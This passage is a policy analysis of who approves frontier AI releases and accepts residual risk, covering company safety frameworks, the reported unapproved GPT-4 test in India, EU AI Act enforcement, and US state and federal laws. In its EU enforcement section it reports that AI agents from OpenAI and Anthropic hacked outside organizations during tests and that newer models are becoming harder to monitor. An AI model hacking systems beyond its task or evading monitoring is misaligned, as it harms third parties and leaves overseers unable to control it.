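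These rules come from the companies' frontier safety frameworks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February. Meta announced the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, also from April, and xAI (2026) put its framework into effect on June 30. Amazon's framework dates from 2025, but the company promised to revisit it at least once a year, so a newer version may exist.

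| Company | Who approves a release when serious risk remains | Who advises | The board's role | What the company promises to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable" | Internal experts, outside experts as needed, and legal, compliance and safety reviewers | None stated | Nothing about the decision |
| Microsoft | "The Executive Officers (or their delegates) will make the final decision" | Unnamed staff, who write a recommendation | General oversight | The model's abilities, test results and risk rating |
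| Meta | "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk"; elsewhere, "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer" | Research and product teams, and reviewers from several fields as needed | Oversight of product and regulatory compliance | Test results, safeguards and the reasons for the decision |
| Amazon | "senior leadership" approves the safeguards and reviews tests of them "as part of a go/no-go decision" | The testing team, which reports to three senior officials | None stated | Information about the safety tests |
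| xAI | Nobody named; xAI proceeds if the risks "are determined to be acceptable" | Not stated | None stated | Nothing about the decision |

None of the five frameworks gives anyone the power to veto a release that the decision-maker has approved. Microsoft's and Meta's frameworks mention their boards only as general overseers, with no stated role in deciding whether to release a particular model.

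### Meta's two officers and Microsoft's executives

If Meta had built the virology model, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk would first rate its risk without safeguards. Meta rates a model as high risk if releasing it could contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack. It may release a high-risk model only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The same two officers therefore influence both how much protection the model needs and whether it has enough.

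Meta's description of the release process lets either the Chief AI Officer or the director approve the model, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. But its section on accountability requires the approval of the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the director. Meta could remove this contradiction by deleting a few words. As written, if the director approved the virology model while the Chief AI Officer was away, the release would comply with one part of the framework and violate another. After an attack, the director could say the final decision was the Chief AI Officer's to make, and the Chief AI Officer could point out that the director had approved the release.

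Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report violations of the framework. All reports will ultimately go to an internal governance team and to the same two officers, so an employee who thought the officers had approved a model improperly would be complaining partly to those officers. At Anthropic, by contrast, a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct must reach at least one company director.

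At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for the AI governance program decide whether to release a model. They receive a recommendation based on three claims: safeguards have lowered the risk to low or medium, the model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk, and Microsoft can deploy it securely. They must also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do.

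The argument about benefits makes Microsoft's approval an unusually clear acceptance of risk. An officer who approved the virology model would be agreeing that its benefits, such as helping vaccine researchers, outweighed the danger from the ten harmful requests it answers each month.

Microsoft's framework doesn't specify how many officers must agree or who they can delegate the decision to, so an officer could delegate it to someone who also runs the product. The officers also lack criteria for two of the five dangers the framework tracks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft is still researching what level of risk to accept for those.

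### Unnamed decision-makers

When an Amazon model crosses a danger threshold, the company reports it to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built it. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards. That term could mean those three people, the chief executive or a larger group. If it means those three, the executive whose team wants to release the model helps approve its safeguards. It is also unclear whether senior leadership makes the final release decision or only reviews the evidence for it.

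Google DeepMind's rule is stronger in one respect, because a model that has reached a danger threshold can't go to the general public until the governance function accepts its residual risk. If that body doesn't meet, the release has to wait. At the higher thresholds, staff must also submit a safety case, a written argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. After release, important changes to the safety case go back to the governance function.

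The governance function could be a committee of safety researchers or a single product executive, and the two would probably make very different decisions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, is positive about most of the new version but calls its governance section "thin".

The function may also consider competitors' models. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Its framework doesn't require a public acknowledgment or the board's agreement in such cases. OpenAI has to acknowledge publicly when it relaxes its safeguards because of a rival's release, and Anthropic needs its board and trust to agree when such a comparison plays a major role.

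xAI handles the total risk of a release better than many developers, because it requires a judgment on each risk and on the "overall systemic risk". The framework doesn't identify who makes that judgment. xAI does mention "risk owners", but only in its section on incidents, where their job is to reduce risks and watch for emergencies. Its governance section consists of two sentences and names no post or committee.

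### An early GPT-4 in India

Even a named body with a clear duty to review releases may have no say in a release if the product team doesn't consult it. This reportedly happened in 2022 to the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its own products, so a single release can involve both companies.

According to Microsoft, the companies set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed this way.

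Some people were using Sydney, a Bing chatbot, months before Microsoft launched it publicly in February 2023. Fortune (2023) described a November 2022 complaint from a user named Gupta, who wrote that Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot. The Microsoft representative who replied didn't understand the problem.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told *The New York Times*, in an account reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test through reports of Bing's strange behavior and did nothing to stop a wider release.

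Microsoft's account has changed over time:

- In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models".
- In June 2024 its spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.
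- In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing there, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

If Madhyamam is right about the confirmation, Shaw's denial was wrong, but the confirmation alone doesn't show that Microsoft lacked approval. Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, but *The New Yorker* drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, also describes the test as unapproved. These accounts may share some sources inside OpenAI, but together they make it likely that Microsoft bypassed the board.

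Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Both points weaken the more innocent explanation suggested by Shaw's mention of a predecessor, that in 2022 the companies were still working out who had to approve what. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about adding the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing.

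According to Hagey, Sam Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the India test. In the winter of 2022, he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the India test informally after a board meeting, according to Madhyamam.

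### How a product team gets around an approval body

The companies' rules required a review before the release of any model that crossed a threshold. In practice, Microsoft could run the test without one. The joint board apparently found out only afterwards, which left it with less influence than a committee that only has to be told about releases in advance.

A technical control would make an approval body much harder to bypass. A company could program its servers to refuse public traffic to a new model until the approver enters a key that the product team doesn't have. A developer that supplies a model to another company could keep the key itself. The product team would then have to break into the system to launch early, rather than just launch without asking. The company would need a backup approver for emergencies, and an executive powerful enough to demand the key could still bypass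 the control.

Calling a release a test is another way around approval. Testing a product on a small share of users is routine, but a test without all the safeguards can carry much of the risk of a full release. Suppose a team gave the virology model to 1 percent of its users before adding the classifier and the account checks. Those users would send about 100 dangerous requests a month, and the model would refuse 95 and answer five. A full launch with every safeguard would lead to ten such answers a month, so the test would carry half the risk of the full release.

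Meta's framework partly covers limited releases. If a model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier ones, Meta must make a preliminary assessment before testing it on a limited share of its users, but the framework doesn't specify who approves the test. Google DeepMind may skip its full capability assessment for a small private release only if its governance function accepts the risk. xAI requires its evaluations before "wider deployment", so a limited trial may not need them.

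Microsoft's current framework might not cover another test like the one in India. It applies mainly to models that Microsoft develops, and to another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to build it. A lightly adapted OpenAI model in Bing would probably fall below that limit, so the framework wouldn't require the executive officers to decide. The model would still come under Microsoft's broader AI governance program, which has a "central pre-release oversight process", according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The framework doesn't mention the joint board with OpenAI.

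How an approval body responds to being bypassed also matters. The joint board could have asked Microsoft to stop the test until the board had reviewed the model, but former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton told *The New Yorker* that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". A team that skips a review without consequences has less reason to ask for one next time, especially if asking could delay its launch.

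### What vague wording costs

Suppose someone used the virology model's answers in an attack, and investigators wanted to know who had accepted the 0.12 percent annual risk. At OpenAI, they would start with the chief executive. At Amazon, they might find ten executives who had all read the safeguards report and all believed someone else had made the decision. At xAI, they could find detailed test results and a conclusion that the risk was acceptable, but no indication of who had reached it. Unless internal records named the person, investigators could not show that anyone had accepted the risk.

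Vague wording can also do harm before a release. An engineer who discovers the night before a launch that the classifier misses requests disguised as veterinary questions needs to know who can stop the launch. An executive who doesn't realize that the decision is theirs has little reason to ask for the risk estimate or question it.

A company's internal rules may be clearer than its public framework. Google DeepMind says its responsibilities are "clearly defined" at every level of the organization, and its staff may know who sits on the governance function. An inquiry with legal powers could also find out. But the public can't tell whether the decision-maker is independent of the product team, or whether the company changed the decision-maker shortly before a difficult release.

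Meta is the only one of the five companies that promises to publish the reasons for a release decision, in a report that covers each area of risk and the internal process behind the release. Even if the report doesn't name who approved the release, readers could at least judge whether the reasons were good. Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk rating but not the argument that its benefits outweigh the residual risk, which is the part of the decision that outsiders would most want to examine.

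### Why the companies want discretion

The companies keep their rules flexible mainly because the science is young. Meta has no fixed set of tests because models keep gaining abilities that require new tests. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they can fit different models and uses. xAI considers it hard to anticipate everything people might do with a general-purpose model. These are good reasons, since a detailed rule from 2024 might require tests that new models now all pass or all fail.

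Google DeepMind says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It also argues that some protections do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. A decision-maker with discretion can take competitors' protections into account, but could also use this argument to excuse a weak safeguard.

These arguments support flexibility about tests, thresholds and safeguards, but they don't justify leaving the decision-maker unnamed. A company could change its tests every month and still name one post that accepts the risk, with a deputy for absences. If it reorganized, it could update the title in its framework, which all five companies already expect to revise regularly. Companies may be reluctant to name a post because its holder could face lawsuits or public anger, but none of the five frameworks gives that reason.

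## The European Union: the company accepts the risk and the regulator can intervene

In the European Union, as elsewhere, the company that develops a frontier AI model accepts its residual risk. Under EU rules, the company is expected to judge that risk by criteria it wrote beforehand and to explain the result to a regulator, the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to order changes to a model or have it withdrawn, but a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

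The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. A model counts if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold covered every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Article 55 requires developers to test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

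The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Act's safety duties in more detail, as ten commitments. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta had not as of May 2026, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Meta must still obey the Act and can expect more questions from the Commission than the signatories get.

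### Setting the limit before testing the model

The Code calls the central decision a "systemic risk acceptance determination". The process starts well before any launch, when the company defines tiers of danger for each systemic risk. For the virology model, the lowest tier might be only repeating textbooks, the next helping someone with basic training make a known virus, and the highest helping an expert design a new one. The company must be able to measure whether a model has reached a tier, and must include at least one tier that the current model hasn't reached. The company also has to describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

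The company then tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It may express the result as a number or only as a word such as "moderate".

Next the company applies a safety margin. If its limit is a 0.5 percent chance of a serious attack each year, a twofold margin would lower that limit to 0.25 percent. The lower estimate for the virology model, 0.12 percent, would pass, and the higher one, 0.6 percent, would fail. A fivefold margin would lower the limit to 0.1 percent, and both estimates would fail. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, and it doesn't explicitly require the company to choose the margin before seeing the test results.

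The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. It can cover ordinary uncertainty, but not a failure like the one that left Anthropic's contractors without classifiers. In the virology example, a similar failure raised the risk fiftyfold, and no company is likely to choose a margin that large.

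The company must find each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable, so that it can't accept the risks one at a time and overlook the total.

If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must not proceed. It has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or take it off the market. The rule covers development and internal use as well as release, and also applies when the company can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

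On paper this is stricter than the US military's system, in which a senior enough official may accept a high risk. Nobody at a company that follows the Code may knowingly accept a risk that fails the company's criteria. But the company writes the criteria and can change them. It must record how and why it changed them and show the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days. The Code requires a company to have its framework in place two weeks before it puts a model on the market but sets no waiting period for updates. A company could therefore loosen a risk tier on Monday, launch on Tuesday and tell the regulator the following Monday. The AI Office could object that the framework no longer met the Code's "state-of-the-art" standard, but by then the model would be in use.

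The Code is clearer than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about what a company must do when the evidence changes after a release. If the company has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds, it must reassess the model and decide again whether the risk is acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute's September findings about unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra could well be such a reason.

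### Four responsibilities, none of them acceptance

The Code divides the work of managing risk into oversight, ownership, support and assurance. It describes an arrangement that it presumes to be good enough, though companies may choose another. The table compares that arrangement with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Code and California's disclosure law. (Microsoft's framework has the same title.)

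| Responsibility | Who holds it in the Code's suggested arrangement | Who holds it in OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight: supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, for EU purposes |
| Ownership: managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | Nobody named |
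| Support and monitoring: helping with risk management and checking it, including by assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products | Nobody named, though the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations |
| Assurance: telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A chief auditor or similar, with internal auditors and outside help as needed | Nobody named, though the framework mentions "legal and compliance reviews" |

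This is close to the design that Campos and colleagues proposed for AI developers. The executives who own the risks also run the business that creates them, so they have a commercial reason to underestimate the risks, but unlike an adviser, they can change the product. The Code balances them with an executive who isn't responsible for launching products.

The Code assigns the decision to accept a risk only to "Signatories", which means whole companies. None of the four responsibilities includes that decision; an owner "manages" a risk, and an oversight body supervises the process. Signatories may proceed if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". xAI's framework uses the same phrase and doesn't identify who makes the determination either. The Code appears to allow this, provided the company defines the other responsibilities clearly.

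None of the ten commitments requires an individual to sign. Before putting a model on the market, a company must write a Model Report, which explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report must also describe how the company decided to proceed. "Our chief executive approved the release on March 3" would satisfy this requirement, but "our leadership reviewed the evidence and approved the release" might too.

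The AI Office can probably find out more than the public about who accepted the 0.12 percent risk. Samwald and colleagues have companies keep track of their key decisions and show them to the office on request. The public gets at most a summary of the Model Report, and the Code doesn't require that summary to describe the decision.

### How OpenAI describes the decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company accepts residual risk but doesn't identify who accepts it. The company reviews its tiers and applies safety margins "in assessing whether to accept residual risk". If the risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, and OpenAI may deploy it. The company also documents its justification, drawing on recommendations from the Safety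 Advisory Group and outside experts.

As an example of a safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that the model did. It did the same with Astra in August. This is a sensible precaution about what the model can do, but it doesn't show how much room OpenAI leaves for safeguards that fail.

The document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for who decides, and there the chief executive or someone he designates accepts the risk. But the two frameworks don't cover the same dangers. The Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the newer document includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. It also adds harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and covers loss of control of a model more broadly.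 An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count only under the newer document. The chief executive presumably accepts that risk too, but readers have to infer this.

The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's framework covers models that give novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Because this baseline is fixed, small increases in risk can't add up unnoticed from one model to the next.

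Other parts fall short of the Code's requirements, at least in the public version. The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and lists none. Microsoft doesn't list any either. OpenAI's public document also doesn't list the safeguards each tier requires. Its top cybersecurity tier closely matches the Critical level, for which OpenAI published safeguards only in September 2026. The AI Office receives an unredacted framework, which may include the missing details.

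### Could the Irish board stop a release?

OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for following the Code. Its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight", but the framework doesn't say that they approve or can veto releases.

The directors could probably still keep a model out of the EU if they were determined to. A company acts through its directors, so if they voted not to offer the virology model, OpenAI would have to persuade them, replace them or have another company in the group become the provider. Any of these would take time and might attract the Commission's attention. The directors also have a reason to be careful, because the Commission would direct its questions and fines at the provider.

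Several things make a refusal unlikely in practice. The framework doesn't identify the directors. If they are OpenAI employees, they would be refusing a launch that their chief executive had approved, and the parent company can presumably replace them. The framework also doesn't entitle the directors to see the Model Report before a launch, and nothing in it stops the release if they don't meet.

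Even a successful refusal would apply only in Europe, so someone could still use the virology model's answers in the United States to prepare an attack in Paris. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better placed to protect Europeans, because it has a documented power to halt a release anywhere. OpenAI presents material updates of the *Frontier Governance Framework* to both bodies "for oversight", but the document doesn't say that either must approve them.

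OpenAI could give the Irish board a real say without changing who decides on releases elsewhere. Under the Code, a Model Report is final once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. If OpenAI made the Irish board's approval one of these, and gave the directors the draft two weeks before launch, no model could properly go on sale in the EU without their agreement. They would then accept the risk together with the chief executive, at least for Europe. The arrangement would work best if some directors didn't work for OpenAI.

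### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers increase in three stages, as Christoph describes. The AI Office can demand documents and information. If those aren't enough, or if its panel of 60 independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

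The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, lets the Commission demand the weights and source code of a model it is evaluating, and access to the servers the model runs on. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the company's own employees have. Where necessary to protect the evaluation, it can also make the company turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. For the virology model, evaluators could test whether the classifier catches disguised requests without the company learning which disguises they tried.

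The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Christoph calculates that for Alphabet, Google's parent company, this would exceed €9 billion. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a formal request for information or refuses access to a model. The company pays all these fines. An executive who accepted an unreasonable risk might lose a bonus or a job because of a fine, but the employer would decide that.

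### Why this isn't approval before release

Under the AI Act, a company can put an AI model on sale unless the Commission intervenes, whereas an aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's certificate before airlines can carry passengers on a new model.

A company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, so the office may first read the justification on launch day. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must first send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. If the virology model's classifier had failed and the model answered 500 dangerous requests a month, it would answer about 350 in those three weeks, before the office received the full test results.

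The Commission gets some earlier notice. Developers must notify it of models that meet the threshold for systemic risk, and each Model Report outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it needs a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act and a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest. This amounts to a veto, but the Commission has to learn of the danger in time to use it. If people can already download the model's weights, an order to withdraw it would come too late.

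This arrangement leaves all the responsibility with the company. The Commission does not accept the risk by reading a report and raising no objection, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company whose model contributed to an attack couldn't cite a government certificate in its defense. The drawback is that nobody representing the public agrees to the risk before the public is exposed to it.

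Approval in advance would also need many more experts. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to the EU news service Agence Europe. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. If 40 people had to approve releases in advance, they could delay harmless ones for months or approve dangerous ones after a quick reading. The office can use a small staff better by concentrating on the few models that worry it most.

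The lack of staff also makes it harder to check what companies report. In November, Pour Demain, two other groups, and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes their proposals, which include building the capacity to verify test results and using every enforcement power, up to removal from the market.

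The Commission does not approve releases, but it could come to influence how much risk companies may accept. If it rejected a company's argument that a 0.6 percent annual chance of an attack was acceptable, other companies would have reason to stay below that figure. It has not yet ruled publicly on any such argument.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could do so in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

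The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organizations during tests. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

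Uuk reports that the Commission later asked for more information on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which OpenAI has acknowledged for Astra.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over testing. Stanciuc describes the opposing view, attributed to people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code supports this broader reading, since companies that follow it must assess risks throughout development and stop work when a risk is unacceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, but it is voluntary and can't give the Commission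 powers that the Act does not grant.

The answer matters beyond these two cases because developers often use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. If the exemption covers that period, the company alone decides whether to accept the risk, and the Commission can intervene only once the model is on the market. If it doesn't, the Commission could ask who at OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the risk of running those tests, and on what evidence.

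Fines are unlikely to come soon. The Commission has to give a company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, and Christoph notes that the Commission's early cases against social media platforms under another EU law produced no fines in their first year. The companies could offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of taking further action. It would be useful for a company to commit to naming the person who must approve any internal test of a dangerous model, since the Code doesn't require this.

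## United States: disclosure laws and proposals for government approval

No American law requires a developer to get the government's approval before releasing a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares these laws, which mainly require disclosure, so the company still accepts the residual risk. In 2026 the White House asked developers to submit models for testing before release, and members of Congress proposed letting an official stop a dangerous model. None of the congressional proposals appears to have become law by early December.

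### California holds companies to their own rules

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures people follow these procedures.

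The law doesn't require a company to name the person who decides or to have that person sign anything. A reference to "senior leadership" would probably be enough, as under the EU's Code.

The duty to follow the framework gives some legal force to whatever the company writes in it. OpenAI's rules give the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. If a product manager released a dangerous model without that approval, OpenAI would probably be breaking state law as well as its own policy. But the same duty gives companies a reason not to name a decision-maker, because they then can't break the law by letting the wrong person decide.

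SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If testers estimated a 0.6 percent annual chance of an attack with the virology model and the company knowingly published 0.12 percent, it could face a penalty. The company could truthfully publish 0.6 percent and still release the model, because the law sets no limit on the risk it may accept.

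California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about 26 minutes, so a large developer has more to fear from damage to its reputation than from the fine. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

State officials receive information but don't decide whether a model can be released. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, and large developers must regularly send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Large developers must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and generally pass those concerns on to officers and directors every quarter. The board could then learn of concerns that management doesn't report,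 though a quarterly update may come after the launch.

### The signature in California's vetoed bill

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. SB 1047 would have required each developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance every year and send it to the attorney general. The statement had to cover

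- the severe harms the model could cause,
- the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them, and
- how the signer had checked that the company was complying, including what material the signer had read.

Most of this is attestation, since an investigator could check whether the signer read the test results. The second item is a description of residual risk. An officer who signed it could not later claim ignorance of the 0.12 percent figure, and would have had good reason to ask how the testers arrived at it. But the officer would not have signed a decision to accept the risk, and the company could submit its first statement after the model was public. An earlier draft required the officer to sign under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

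The bill would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. This would have limited the risks a company could accept, although the company would have been the first to judge what was reasonable.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems can do. He did not object specifically to the officer's signature.

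Newsom's objection about model size can't fully explain his veto of SB 1047, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The more important difference is that SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its requirement for an officer's signature.

### New York drops its limit on risk

New York's legislature included a similar prohibition in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025. A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The developer also had to make senior staff responsible for compliance. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

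Under that text, no official would have judged a model before its release, but a court could have judged the company's decision afterwards. Suppose a company could reduce the virology model's risk from 0.6 to 0.12 percent by spending two weeks fixing the classifier, but launched without the fix. The attorney general would have had a good argument that the risk was unreasonable, even if the company had disclosed it.

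Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the amended law closely follows SB 53 in many respects. The amendments removed the prohibition on unreasonable risk. They also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

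Under the amended law, New York could still act if the company lied about the 0.6 percent risk, broke its own framework or failed to report an incident. The state would have a much weaker case against a company that disclosed the risk and followed its framework. The amendment makes it easier to comply in both states, but it removes the one provision that would have let a New York court rule that the risk itself was unacceptable.

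### Federal testing without a veto

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the federal government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. A June 2026 executive order extended the idea by asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) explained in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

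Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by late June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their models and the White House was urging Meta to join. The administration finished its testing framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not published it as of September, so outsiders couldn't see what the testers look for or what happens when they find a problem.

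The government only advises in this arrangement, but its advice could be useful because its experts may know from classified sources what methods attackers are trying. If they told the chief executive that the virology model's classifier misses disguised requests, a later decision to release the model would be much better informed. The public wouldn't learn of the warning, though, and a company could advertise that the government had tested its model without mentioning the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. Publishing the testing framework and a short summary of each result would be a good start.

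In September President Trump and six AI companies also signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord may improve how companies decide whether to accept residual risk, but it leaves that decision with them.

### A test that developers must take but needn't pass

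In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced models to take part in a new Department of Energy testing program before deploying them. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

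The bill would make it illegal to release a model if the developer didn't cooperate with testing, but it stops short of government approval because the model wouldn't have to achieve any particular result. If the department's testers found a 0.6 percent annual chance of an attack, the company could still release the virology model as long as it had handed over everything they asked for. The department would use what it learned to write a plan for permanent federal oversight, which could include licensing, and Congress would then have to decide whether to adopt it.

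### The FRONTIER Act: weighing benefits, with an emergency brake

The most detailed federal bill is Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Unlike SB 53, it sets a standard for how much residual risk is acceptable. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

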